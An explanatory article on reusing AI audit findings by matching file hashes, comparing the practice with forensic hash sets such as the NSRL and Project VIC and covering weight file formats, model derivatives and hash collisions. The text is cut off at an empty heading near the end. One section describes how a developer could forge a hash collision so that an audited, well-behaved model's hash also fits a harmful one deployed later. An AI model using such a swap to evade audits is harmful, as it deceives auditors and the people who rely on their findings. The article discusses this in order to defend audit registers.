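# Reusing AI audit results by file hash: what forensic hash sets can and cannot teach about copies of model weights

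## What are a file hash, model weights and an audit?

A file hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from the bytes of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files in practice never do, so a hash can identify a file's exact contents. Forensic laboratories keep databases of the hashes of catalogued files, called hash sets, and use them to skip or flag familiar files on a seized disk. An AI model also consists of files. If an auditor has examined one model, and a model in use elsewhere has the same hash, the auditor might accept the earlier findings instead of repeating the work. How much of an audit can be reused this way, especially after someone has modified the model, depends on what a hash can show, what the model's files contain and what auditors report.

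### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of practically any length and returns an output of fixed length, called the hash or digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The *Secure Hash Standard* (2012), in which the US standards institute NIST defines the SHA family, requires the input to be shorter than 2^64 bits. This limit is over two million terabytes, far larger than any model file. The function processes the file in 64-byte blocks and mixes each block into a running 256-bit value, so the final value depends on every bit. No step is random, so the same bytes give the same digest on any machine. The file's name and date do not affect it.

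A very small change in the input produces a completely different digest. Osterrieder (2026), in *L03 Hash Functions*, prints the SHA-256 digests of one word with and without a capital letter:

| Input | SHA-256 digest |
| --- | --- |
| blockchain | ef7797e13d3a75526946a3bcf00daec9fc9c9c4d51ddc7cc5df888f74dd434d1 |
| Blockchain | 625da44e4eaf58d61cf048d168aa6f5e492dea166d8bb54ec06c30de07db57e1 |

In the usual text encoding, the letters b and B differ in a single bit. The two digests differ in 130 of their 256 bits, about as many as two random numbers would. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect. Because of it, someone who has only the digests cannot tell a copy of a model with one changed bit from an unrelated file.

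There are far more possible files than digests, so some different files must share a digest, and the function's security depends on how hard they are to find. *Collision resistance* means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest. *Second-preimage resistance* means that nobody given one input can feasibly find a different input with the same digest. The survey *SoK of Used Cryptography in Blockchain* (2019) gives nearly the same definitions. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) estimates that finding a SHA-256 collision would take about 2^128 attempts. At a trillion attempts a second, that would take about ten billion billion years. Among older functions, Osterrieder lists MD5 as broken and SHA-1 as deprecated.

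The property that matters depends on who chooses the files. An outsider who wants to pass off a harmful model as one that has passed an audit must match a digest he doesn't control, so he has to defeat second-preimage resistance. A developer who prepares both the file for the auditor and the file for release only needs to find a collision, which is easier.

### What a weight file holds

Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Together with the architecture (the plan for which calculations run in what order) and the software that carries it out, they determine what the model computes. Most of that computation is multiplication and addition. For example, if the weights are (0.50, −1.20, 0.30, 0.80) and the input is (2, 1, 0, 1), the network multiplies each input number by its weight and adds the products to get 1.00 − 1.20 + 0 + 0.80 = 0.60. A large language model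 does this with billions of weights for every piece of text it produces.

A weight file stores these numbers in tensors, which are arrays with a fixed shape. A tensor can have one dimension, like a list, two, like a table, or more. Each tensor has a name, which the software uses to determine where it belongs in the network.

The file must also set how many bits each number gets. A common choice is bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google developed for machine learning. Google Cloud describes it as having one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and seven for the mantissa, which holds its significant digits. With seven mantissa bits, the format can store magnitudes between 1 and 2 only in steps of 1/128, so the weight −1.20 becomes −1.203125. In exchange, each weight takes up only two bytes, and a model with eight billion weights fits into about 16 gigabytes.

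Two file formats are common for openly available models. One is safetensors, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models for download. It replaced pickle, an older format whose files can run arbitrary code when a program loads them; as PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains, the newer format allows only numerical tensor data. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a header, which is structured text that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position. The rest of the file is the numbers, packed without gaps. The sample entry in the library's documentation, Hugging Face's *safetensors*, describes a tensor of 16-bit numbers with shape 1 × 16 × 256, which makes 4,096 numbers and 8,192 bytes. The header may also contain free-form notes. The model's calculations don't use them, but the hash covers them because they are part of the file.

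The other container, GGUF, came out of the llama.cpp project in August 2023, according to PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* (2026), an entry in the UK National Archives' registry of file formats. Its designers wanted a single file that would run on consumer hardware without any companions. ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, therefore makes room in the file for material that a safetensors model normally keeps in separate files beside the weights:

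- the configuration, which records the architecture: how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and so on;
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces (tokens) and gives each piece the number under which the model knows it;
- the chat template, which arranges a conversation in the layout that the model expects, with markers for where each speaker begins.

A change to any of these can change a model's answers while every weight stays the same. The hash of a GGUF file covers whichever of them the file contains, while the hash of a safetensors file covers only the weights and the header. Neither format includes the program that runs the model. A stored computation graph could let software run a model without its own implementation of the architecture, but ggml lists this only as a future extension. A large model may also be split into several files, called shards, each with its own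 hash. The GGUF naming convention allows shard names that end in "00003-of-00009", and a model split that way has nine hashes.

### Fine-tuning, adapters, quantisation and merges

People who download a model often change it before they use it. Most of these changes are one of four operations, each of which can be illustrated with the four weights above.

Fine-tuning is further training on new data, such as a company's customer correspondence. For each weight, the training software computes a gradient, which is how fast the model's error rises as the weight increases. It then subtracts the gradient times a small step size from the weight. With gradients of (−1, 0.5, 2, −3) and a step size of 0.01, the weights (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8) become (0.51, −1.205, 0.28, 0.83). Fine-tuning repeats this update many times.

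An adapter has a similar effect without changing the original weights. The developer trains a small additional set of numbers, say (0.10, −0.10, 0.20, −0.20), and the software adds their effect while the model runs. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), saves space by storing the addition to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds 16.8 million weights, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 hold 65,536 numbers in total. If the user loads the adapter alongside the original, the original file keeps its hash even though the running model behaves differently. The user can also merge the adapter into the weights and save a new file. GGUF has a file type for adapters, but ggml's to-do list still includes working out how an adapter's metadata should tie it to one exact base model, so that nobody can apply it to the wrong one.

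Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. One simple method divides every weight by a common scale and rounds the result to a whole number. If the whole numbers may run from −7 to 7, which fits into four bits, the scale for the example is 1.20 ÷ 7, or about 0.171, and the file holds the scale and the integers (3, −7, 2, 5). To use the weights, the software multiplies the integers by the scale and gets (0.514, −1.200, 0.343, 0.857). The rounding is permanent. Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes how the company's Transformers library converts a quantised GGUF file back to 32-bit numbers for further training, but the first weight is still about 0.514 after the conversion, not the original 0.50.

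A merge combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, most simply by averaging them. The models need tensors of the same shape and are usually fine-tuned versions of one ancestor. If the second model has the weights (0.70, −1.00, 0.10, 0.60), the average is (0.60, −1.10, 0.20, 0.70). GGUF has optional fields for the number of parent models and their names. Whoever makes the file fills them in, so they are the maker's claim about the model's origin.

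The same input as before, (2, 1, 0, 1), now gives five different results:

| Model | Weights in effect | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.50, −1.20, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.600 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.51, −1.205, 0.28, 0.83 | 0.645 |
| With adapter | 0.60, −1.30, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.500 |
| Quantised | 0.514, −1.200, 0.343, 0.857 | 0.686 |
| Merged | 0.60, −1.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.800 |

A model made from another in any of these ways is a derivative. In this example fine-tuning changed the output least and the merge changed it most, but only because of the numbers chosen. The example does not show whether a change of this size, spread over billions of weights, would leave a full model's behaviour much the same or remove a safeguard. Saving a derivative as a new weight file changes the hash, but nobody can tell from the new hash which operation was used or how much it changed the weights.

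### What an audit produces, and what it costs

An AI audit is a documented examination of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Some findings are numbers, such as the share of tasks, like fixing software bugs, that the model completes (a capability score) or the share of harmful requests it declines (a refusal rate). Other findings are descriptions. For example, red-teamers, who test a model by acting as attackers, can report that a particular way of asking got the model to explain something it should have withheld.

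All of these depend on the test conditions as well as on the weights. This is clearest for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use software tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A low score under a tight limit may therefore reflect the limit more than the model, so an auditor who reuses the score needs to know the limit too.

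Agents have also become expensive to test. The Hugging Face community article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026) collects the figures. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that tests agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models on nine benchmarks. One pass through PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Most of that goes to model fees, about $400 per paper for OpenAI's o1, and much of the rest pays for an automated judge.

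A single run is often not enough, because agents' results vary between runs. On τ-bench, a customer service test, performance can drop from 60% on one run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Running the leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000, and that cost is hard to reduce. Researchers have cut the computation for older benchmarks of fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the best comparable saving for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5. These dollar figures cover computing, model fees and automated grading, but not the working time of human red-teamers.

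Much of this money pays for repeated work. Hugging Face's article describes a developer paying for a set of tests, an academic group paying to reproduce part of it, an audit organisation paying again for the versions it cares about, and a journalist paying once more to check the leaderboard. The article proposes that testers publish their full logs in a shared format so that the next team can build on them. But a log is useful to that team only if it concerns the same model, or one similar enough that the results carry over. A matching hash can show that the model is the same. A fine-tuned, quantised or merged copy won't match, so the auditor has to decide on other grounds whether the results carry over. This raises the general question of when an auditor may apply a finding about one file to another.

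## How do forensic laboratories use hash sets to skip known files?

Police forensic examiners have reused findings about identical files since the late 1990s. A seized computer can hold hundreds of thousands of files, and most, such as icons and help pages, came with the operating system or ordinary programs. To avoid looking at the same files on every machine, examiners use hash sets to find them and set them aside, a practice called known-file filtering.

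### The workflow

A typical examination has six steps:

1. The examiner copies the whole disk, including the space that deleted files occupied. This copy is the image, and all later work uses it, so that the original stays unchanged.
2. Forensic software finds the files in the image and computes a hash of each one. This can take hours on a large disk, but the examiner doesn't need to be there.
3. The software looks up each hash in the laboratory's hash sets.
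4. If the hash is on an ignore list, the software hides the file or leaves it out of later processing.
5. If the hash is on an alert list, the software flags the file, and the examiner opens it to confirm what it is.
6. The examiner searches and examines the remaining files, which matched nothing.

The Sleuth Kit's *Hash Database Help* describes three databases that Autopsy, a free forensic program, can use. One is a public database of software files, another lists files to ignore, and the third lists files that should trigger an alert. A laboratory can fill the last two from its own cases. A suspect can't hide a file from the lookup by renaming it, but can by changing one byte. If a file on the ignore list goes unmatched, the examiner spends a little extra time on it, but an unmatched file on the alert list may be missed evidence.

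### The National Software Reference Library

NIST runs the public database, the National Software Reference Library (NSRL). Guttman, in *The National Software Reference Library*, dates it to 1999, when law enforcement agencies asked NIST to collect software and publish data about traceable applications. Doug White, who manages the library, says in NIST's *Software Library Helps Law Enforcement Catch Dangerous Criminals* that the FBI made its request in 2001.

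NIST buys most of the software and tries to get everything on the major retailers' best-seller lists. Manufacturers donate some of the rest. NIST keeps the packages on more than a kilometre of shelves in an unmarked room in Gaithersburg, Maryland, which it treats like an evidence locker. According to NIST's *NSRL Frequently Asked Questions*, the library may not publish a file's hash unless it has the original copy. NIST takes these precautions so that, if a defence lawyer disputes a match in court, it can trace the hash to the box the file came from.

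Staff unpack each product, including any archives inside it, and hash the files. NIST publishes the results free of charge as the Reference Data Set (RDS). NIST's *National Software Reference Library Reference Dataset Version 3* (2023) gives the current layout of a file record:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| sha256, sha1, md5 | Three hashes of the file's contents |
| file_name | The file's original name |
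| file_size | Its length in bytes |
| package_id | A number that leads to the software package: its name, version, manufacturer, operating system, language and type of application |

Until version 3, the RDS was a set of text files. NIST's *Data Formats of the NSRL Reference Data Set (RDS) Distribution* lists eight fields for the old file record: SHA-1, MD5, a simple checksum called CRC32, file name, file size, and codes for the product, the operating system and special cases. Version 3 is an SQLite database, which users can search and filter directly, and it adds SHA-256 hashes.

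NIST could add SHA-256 hashes because it still had the files. Nobody can work out a file's SHA-256 hash from its MD5 or SHA-1 hash, so an organisation that keeps only hashes can't move to a stronger function when the old one breaks. A register of audited AI models would have the same problem if it kept the hashes but not the weights.

NIST publishes a full database every March and a file of changes every quarter. Each file of changes comes with the expected hash of the updated database, so users can check that the update worked. NIST's *Current RDS Hash Sets* lists release 2026.06.1, dated 1 June 2026, with separate sets for modern PCs, older PCs, Android and iOS.

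The RDS grew from half a billion records in August 2019 to more than a billion in March 2022, as NIST reported when it introduced version 3. It contains far fewer distinct files than records, because the same file often comes with several products and gets a record for each. For an earlier release, NIST's *General Information* offered a reduced set of 29.3 million hashes, one for each distinct file. Some records describe only part of a file. The security blog Hexacorn, in *Analysing NSRL data set for fun and because… curious*, counted hundreds of thousands of entries for internal sections of program files. These entries can help with malware analysis, but they will hardly ever match a file on a suspect's disk.

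### HashKeeper, Project VIC and CAID

HashKeeper, which the US National Drug Intelligence Center created in 1998, instead collected hashes that investigators donated, usually from computers they had seized. The center estimates in *HashKeeper* that the program halved the number of files to examine in most cases.

NIST points out that nobody can trace a HashKeeper entry to its source, and that the collection is not generally admissible as evidence in a US court. An entry consists of a file name and an MD5 hash, so a later examiner has to trust whoever donated it. But HashKeeper could cover files that aren't sold, including illegal images, which NIST is not allowed to possess and therefore can't hash.

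Larger alert sets for child abuse images came later. In the United States, task forces and federal agencies started Project VIC in 2012. Route Fifty's *Finding child victims in a haystack of forensic images* (2015) reports that police officers around the world had been repeatedly examining the same images. The project pooled MD5 hashes so that an officer could check which images someone had already categorised. According to Thorn's *Promoting New Technologies to Fight Child Abuse*, this can classify up to 85% of the material in advance. The shared collection holds over 65 million hashes of both illegal and harmless files, according to *Project VIC ecosystem*, from the child-protection site Stella Polaris. Project VIC also gives police software that recognises altered copies of an image, which exact hashes miss.

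The UK's Child Abuse Image Database (CAID) went live in December 2014 and holds the images and videos themselves as well as data about them. It had 13 million images in 2019 and was growing by half a million every two months, according to the Home Office's *Pioneering new tools to be rolled out in fight against child abusers*. The Home Office's *Child Abuse Image Database (CAID)* (2024) quotes police feedback that a case with 10,000 images used to take up to three days to review and now takes an hour. Three eight-hour days would mean about 420 images an hour, so if officers still work at that speed, all but a few hundred of the 10,000 must have matched files already in the database. These figures come from an officer's description of a typical case, not a measurement.

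CAID tools can also use an ignore list. NIST's *Non-RDS Hash Sets* offers one covering 636,272 harmless multimedia files, three quarters of them PNG images, so the software can hide clip art and flag illegal pictures in the same pass.

Alert lists can't find new material, because a newly made image has no entry. Police Chief Magazine's *Project VIC* therefore warns that investigators who rely on hash sets alone are likely to overlook new victims. Lists can also raise false alarms. Several investigators have told NIST that their software reported ten or so "hacker" files on a machine. NIST believes someone had marked every file from certain hacking programs as suspicious, including common files that harmless programs also use.

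### How many files match

Rowe (2012), in *Testing the National Software Reference Library*, measured how much of a real disk the NSRL covers. His collection had 2,337 drives from 21 countries, most of them bought as used equipment. They held 36.0 million files, 13.0 million of them distinct. Rowe looked up the SHA-1 hash of each file in the RDS as it stood in August 2011, and found just under a third:

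| Files | Share found in the NSRL |
| --- | --- |
| All files | 32.7% |
| Presentations | 68.0% |
| Executables (programs) | 64.8% |
| From Germany | 46.5% |
| From Canada | 43.5% |
| From China | 32.6% |
| From Mexico | 24.1% |
| From Pakistan | 23.0% |
| From Israel | 12.3% |

The figure for executables is low given that NIST sets out to collect programs. The figure for presentations is surprisingly high, probably because many of them come with games and documentation. Rowe also grouped the files by vendor or product, using the names of the folders where programs are installed. Of 3,360 such names, 51% had no files in the NSRL, and 74% had matches for less than a tenth of their files.

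Rowe found no sign of wrong hashes, so the problem was missing ones. At the time, NIST hashed the files in a software package without running the software, so it missed everything that a program creates during use. (NIST now includes files from installed software too.) Some of the missing files were very common. One 56-byte file, apparently a default part of the operating system, appeared 912,013 times, or 2.5% of the files in the collection. Rowe proposed adding 937,570 hashes of files that appeared on at least five drives or closely resembled NSRL files in name and location. These would have covered another 2.6 million files and raised the match rate to about 40%.

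Rowe also tried the NSRL on malware. A virus scanner found 6,875 suspicious files on 48 of the drives, and 93 of these had hashes in the NSRL, so a laboratory that automatically hid every NSRL match would have hidden all 93. The NSRL listed none of them in its "Hacker Tool" category, and listed most as part of the MSDN Library, a Microsoft product for software developers. The scanner reported file names without their folders, so Rowe may have confused some infected files with clean ones of the same name. NIST doesn't offer the NSRL as a virus detector, and calls its files "known" rather than good or bad.

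Seven years earlier, NIST staff members White and Ogata had reported much higher figures in *Identification of Known Files on Computer Systems* (2005), where filtering with the NSRL reduced the data by up to 95% in laboratory tests and up to 80% in the field.

These numbers don't contradict Rowe's, because they measure different things. White and Ogata reported their best results, while Rowe gave the average over all his drives, some of which may have matched far better than 32.7%. The laboratory tests used known reference systems, and White and Ogata called the results a theoretical upper bound. A used drive also holds its owner's documents, downloaded web pages, software updates and programs that NIST never bought. The units may also differ, since White and Ogata wrote of the amount of data and Rowe counted files. A few large system files can take up more space than thousands of small ones.

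An out-of-date hash set can exclude far fewer files than a current one. NIST told users of one forensic program that if it was excluding fewer than 10% of files in Windows 7 cases, a newer version of the hash set should raise this to 90%. Windows 7 was new, and the older set lacked most of its files.

Rowe later repeated the test on a larger collection of 4,018 drives with 262.7 million files, described in *Identifying forensically uninteresting files in a large corpus* (2015). The NSRL covered 23.8% of the files, down from 32.7% in the earlier test. He notes that the share of files it recognises on a typical drive falls as drives get bigger. But the drop between the two tests doesn't measure how quickly coverage is declining, because the collections differ in other ways too. For example, almost half the files in the later one came from 157 computers at his own school.

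To exclude more files, Rowe added nine clues that a file is uninteresting. For example, the same contents may appear on many drives, or the file may have appeared in the same minute as dozens of others, which suggests an automatic installation. He excluded a file if at least two clues applied, with exceptions for files that looked deliberately hidden. Together with the NSRL, this removed 77.4% of the collection. In a sample he checked by hand, 23 of the 14,126 excluded files were interesting or possibly interesting. The error rate is low, but these exclusions rest partly on guesses from a file's surroundings. NIST examines the software it buys, but nobody had first examined identical copies of these files.

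A Microsoft study found a much lower figure. Jonas, Herley and colleagues (2011), in *A Large-Scale Study of File Prevalence*, collected reports on installed programs from 20.7 million Windows computers and found 36.9 million distinct files, of which the NSRL had 98,594, or 0.26%. They counted each distinct file once, however many computers had it, while Rowe counted every copy. If 99 computers share one file and a hundredth has a different one, a hash set with only the common file covers half of the distinct files but 99% of the copies. An examiner's workload depends on copies, so Rowe's figure is the better guide to time saved.

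The Microsoft data also show why no list will ever be complete. Over half of the distinct files appeared on only one computer, and many of these came from large companies such as Microsoft and Adobe. Jonas and colleagues compared two installations of the same program, made ten days apart, and found 64 pairs of files with the same names and sizes but different hashes, although the files in each pair almost certainly did the same thing. An examiner who relied on hashes would have had to treat all the later files as new.

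Common files are much easier to cover. Once a million computers had reported their files, 99.7% of the files reported by another computer were already on record. The NSRL's gaps therefore come partly from how NIST collects files. A list gathered from computers in use would match far more copies, but its owner would have only the hashes and not the files themselves, as with HashKeeper.

### Hours saved on a million files

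Suppose a seized computer has a million files, which is more than most drives in Rowe's tests had, though his school's computers averaged about 800,000. At his 2012 match rate, the software would set aside 327,000 files and leave 673,000.

The saving depends on how long an examiner would have spent on each file. The Home Office gives a speed for one kind of work: officers grade up to 200 abuse images an hour, or one every 18 seconds. If every file took that long, examining all million would take 5,000 hours. The filter would save 1,635 of these, about 41 working weeks of 40 hours. Other match rates give very different results:

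| Share of files set aside | Hours saved | Hours left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% (White and Ogata, best laboratory result) | 4,750 | 250 |
| 80% (White and Ogata, best field result) | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 77.4% (Rowe 2015, with the added clues) | 3,870 | 1,130 |
| 32.7% (Rowe 2012) | 1,635 | 3,365 |
| 23.8% (Rowe 2015, NSRL alone) | 1,190 | 3,810 |

The real savings are probably smaller. Examiners don't open a million files one by one, and the files that match the NSRL are often the quickest to dismiss, such as icons and program components. At one second each, skipping the 327,000 matches would save only 91 hours.

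Each match in known-file filtering saves so little that the method needs a very large number of matches to be worthwhile. There are far fewer AI models than files, but a single match could save an auditor thousands of dollars in testing if the earlier result still applies.

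## When does a hash match justify reusing an earlier finding?

An examiner who skips a file because of its hash relies on an argument, and an auditor who reused an AI audit would rely on the same one:

1. The two files have the same hash, so they contain the same bytes.
2. Files with the same bytes share every property that depends on the bytes alone, so a finding about such a property holds for both.
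3. The earlier finding answers the question that matters now.

Each step can fail, and each for a different reason.

### Accidental collisions

Different files can share a hash by accident, but with SHA-256 this is so unlikely that an auditor can ignore it. A register of n different files contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the hash function's outputs behave like random numbers, each pair has one chance in 2^256 of sharing a hash, so the probability of any collision is at most n(n − 1)/2 divided by 2^256 (the birthday bound). For a billion files, which form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, the bound is about 4 × 10^−60, far smaller than the chance of a clerical error in the register.

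Real files contain many repeated patterns, which might make their hashes less random. Mead (2006) tested this in *Unique File Identification in the National Software Reference Library*, using 10.5 million distinct files from NIST's collection. No two had the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash, and both sets of hashes passed all his statistical tests for randomness. NIST also recorded CRC-32, a simple checksum with only 32 bits. Random 32-bit values would produce about 13,000 colliding pairs among that many files, and Mead counted 15,364 collisions. Many came from files with the checksum FFFFFFFF, which results from a technique that allows a file's contents to be verified without a stored checksum.

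### Deliberate collisions

People can also produce collisions on purpose. MD5 and SHA-1, like SHA-256, mix each block of a file into a running value. An attacker adds computed, random-looking blocks to two files until their running values match. If the rest of both files is identical, the values stay equal to the end.

The first attacks on MD5 needed two files that were identical except for the blocks that produced the collision. A later version, the chosen-prefix collision, can start from any two files. To demonstrate it, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Vulnerability of software integrity and code signing applications to chosen-prefix collisions*, wrote one program that prints "Hello World" once and another that prints "Goodbye World" endlessly. They appended 832 bytes to each. Both programs still worked, but they now had the same MD5 hash, so a digital signature on the harmless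 one was also valid for the other. The computation took less than two days on a PlayStation 3.

A developer could use this method to cheat an auditor. He prepares a well-behaved model and a harmful one, adds computed blocks so that their hashes match, and submits the well-behaved one. The auditor tests it and registers its hash. The developer then deploys the harmful model, whose hash matches the registered one. Albertini and Stevens note in *Hash collisions and exploitations* that most file formats tolerate added data. In a weight file, the blocks could probably go in a tensor that the model never uses, where random-looking numbers wouldn't stand out. A developer could also make one audit cover a series of models. In *Chosen-prefix collisions*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger describe twelve PDF files with the same MD5 hash.

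In a collision attack, the attacker can't choose the hash the two files will share, so he has to prepare both files before the auditor sees either. Mead concluded that the attacks on MD5 didn't threaten the NSRL, because NIST hashes software from known suppliers itself and accepts no hashes from outside. Someone who wanted to disguise an illegal picture as a known file would have to match a hash already in the library, which isn't practical even for MD5. An AI auditor, however, normally gets the file from the developer, who may have a reason to swap it later, so an audit register needs collision resistance as well as second-preimage resistance. If the auditor also copies the hash from the developer's paperwork, the developer can supply the wrong hash without needing a collision.

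Attackers have already used collisions to transfer an approval to something the approver never saw. Stevens's *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks* describes how researchers obtained an ordinary website certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. They had built a second certificate that had the same MD5 hash and allowed its holder to vouch for any website. Each collision took about a day on 215 PlayStation 3 consoles. The researchers also had to predict the serial number the company would insert, and succeeded on the fourth weekend they tried. The makers of Flame, espionage malware discovered in 2012, used a collision to make their program look like a genuine Windows update.

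Certificate authorities must now put at least 64 unpredictable bits in each serial number, so that nobody can compute a collision in advance. An auditor could similarly write a random value into the header of a model file before hashing the file. But the developer would then have to deploy the auditor's version of the file, so it is easier to choose a collision-resistant hash function.

### MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-2 in 2026

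| Function | Making two files with the same hash | Matching the hash of an existing file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MD5 | Seconds on an ordinary computer | No practical attack |
| SHA-1 | About $11,000 at 2020 prices | No practical attack |
| SHA-256 | No attack on the full function | No attack on the full function |

According to Stevens, the basic collision attack on MD5 took 2^40 hash computations in 2004 and 2^16 by 2009. Making two arbitrary files collide takes longer, but only a few hours.

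Researchers produced the first SHA-1 collision in 2017. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* reported the first chosen-prefix collision three years later, computed on 900 graphics processors over two months. It estimated that repeating the work on cheap rented processors would cost $45,000. One round of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about as much, at $40,000, so a developer who can afford extensive testing could also afford to cheat with a collision. NIST plans to phase out SHA-1 by the end of 2030 and recommends SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, or the newer SHA-3.

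SHA-256 puts each block through 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure their progress by how many of these they can attack. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* describes a collision that took 1.2 hours to compute. Attacks had been stuck at 31 steps for more than a decade, but 2026 brought several advances:

- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, were the first to get past 31 steps, with a theoretical attack.
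- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, raised the practical record to 35 steps.
- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, reached 38 steps of SHA-256 in June; the 39 in the title refers to its longer relative, SHA-512. The 38-step attack needs about 2^104.3 computations, or 800 billion years at a trillion a second. Their 36-step attack needs 2^58.1, or about four days at that speed.

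*Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of finding an input that produces a given digest. Its attacks reach 47 steps of SHA-256 and improve on the known attack on full MD5, but they are still theoretical.

SHA-256 is therefore safe to use in an audit register today. The remaining 26 steps are a large margin, but nobody can say how many years they will last, and AI could shorten that time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and improved an attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, is confident that established hash functions will survive, because their designers avoid mathematical structure that an attacker could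 exploit and cryptanalysts have spent thousands of hours on them, mostly without success. He wrote this in July, before OpenAI released 376 papers of AI-generated mathematical results. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, points out that none of those papers was about cryptography, and sees no AI progress yet on the cryptography that matters most.

A register can prepare for a break in SHA-256 with little extra work by recording a SHA-3 digest beside the SHA-256 one. SHA-3 has a different internal design, so an attack on one would probably not work on the other.

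A sound hash function doesn't help if people compare only part of the digest. Stevens and colleagues admit that at least two of them usually check only the first and last three bytes. An attacker can match those six bytes of any digest, including a SHA-256 digest, in about 2^48 attempts, which takes under five minutes at a trillion attempts per second.

### Findings that depend on more than the file

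Some important findings depend on more than a file's bytes. Mead mentions that investigators can use hashes to look for unlicensed software. A match shows that a program is on the computer, but a pirated copy can be identical to a paid-for one, so the investigator must also check whether the owner has a licence. Similarly, a password-cracking program may be suspicious on an accountant's laptop but not on that of a security tester, who may need it for work.

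Most audit findings about AI models depend on context in this way. A company that deploys a model usually gives it a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that come before the user's text. Many companies also connect the model to tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. The following findings are invented, but typical:

| Finding | What it depends on besides the weights |
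| --- | --- |
| The model has eight billion weights | Nothing |
| It gives a particular answer to a particular question | The software that runs it, its settings and the system prompt |
| It declines 97% of harmful requests | All of these, and the choice of requests |
| It completes 40% of a set of programming tasks | The software, settings and prompt, the choice of tasks, the tools and the limit on computing |
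| The service blocks instructions for making weapons | All of the model's conditions, and any filters outside the model |

An auditor can make such findings easier to reuse by recording the test conditions. "The model declines 97% of harmful requests" may be false for a service with a different system prompt. If the finding also specifies the system prompt, the software and the 500 requests used, it should hold for any identical copy tested the same way, apart from random variation between runs. Anyone who reuses the finding then has to compare the deployment with those conditions, which takes more work than comparing two hashes.

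An earlier finding can sometimes be reused even if the test conditions were different. If a model failed at a task with good tools and plenty of computing time, it will probably fail with worse tools and less time. But a failure with poor tools or little time doesn't show that the model would fail with better tools or more time. According to Birch, Claude Mythos Preview worked largely on its own for about 60 hours before it found the weakness in HAWK. An auditor who stopped it after one hour could easily have concluded that it couldn't do such work.

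### Known files and safe files

An earlier examination may also have had a different purpose. NIST labels the files in the NSRL "known" rather than good or bad, on the advice of a steering committee of law enforcement officials, because the right classification can depend on the case. The library includes encryption programs, hacking tools and steganography programs, which hide messages inside other files. It lists an application type for each product, so an examiner who considers steganography suspicious can pick out those programs. An examiner who hides every match without checking application types will hide the hacking tools too.

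A match with the NSRL proves what a file is, but not that it's safe. The same would be true in an audit register. If the auditor tested only whether a model could write malware, a match doesn't show whether the model gives dangerous advice about chemistry. Even a relevant result may be good enough for one user and not for another. A company that uses a model to summarise its own reports can tolerate a lower refusal rate than one that offers the model to the public. A register should therefore record what the auditor tested and measured, and let its users decide what is acceptable. Recording only "passed" would hide the scope of the audit and the standard the auditor applied.

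The false alerts about "hacker" files described earlier come from a related mistake. Someone apparently gave every file in a package a label that only the package as a whole deserved. NIST advises investigators that when only a few such alerts appear, they are very likely false.

An AI register could make this mistake too, because many models share files. Suppose an auditor finds a model dangerous and the register flags all of its files, including a tokenizer that fifty other models also use. All fifty would then trigger an alert. The opposite error, clearing a model because some of its files match an audited one, is more dangerous. If one of a model's nine shards matches, the other eight may still be different. An audit finding applies to the complete set of files the auditor tested, so a match has to cover all of them.

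### Findings that expire

A finding can also become outdated while the file stays the same. When Mead published his study in 2006, nobody had produced a SHA-1 collision. The function hasn't changed since, but by 2020 a collision cost only about $11,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics, and its designers then withdrew it from NIST's selection process. In both cases the earlier finding was that people had looked for a weakness and not found one, so its reliability depended on how good their search was.

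Safety auditors often report whether they could get an AI model to do something dangerous. If the model did it under recorded conditions, that result holds for every identical copy, but if the testers failed, their result holds only until someone finds a better method, such as a new way of prompting or more capable tools.

Findings about a model's abilities can quickly become outdated. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that the model could find mistakes in how programmers had implemented cryptographic algorithms. In July 2026 it announced that the model could also find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. An auditor who had relied on the launch results would have underestimated the model. The shared name doesn't prove that the weights were the same both times, but more time or a better way of setting the model to work can be enough to produce such a discovery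 without new weights.

A register should give the date and methods of every test, and anyone relying on a negative result should first check whether testing has improved since. A matching hash doesn't show this, because an unchanged file has the same hash no matter how much time has passed.

### Conditions for reuse

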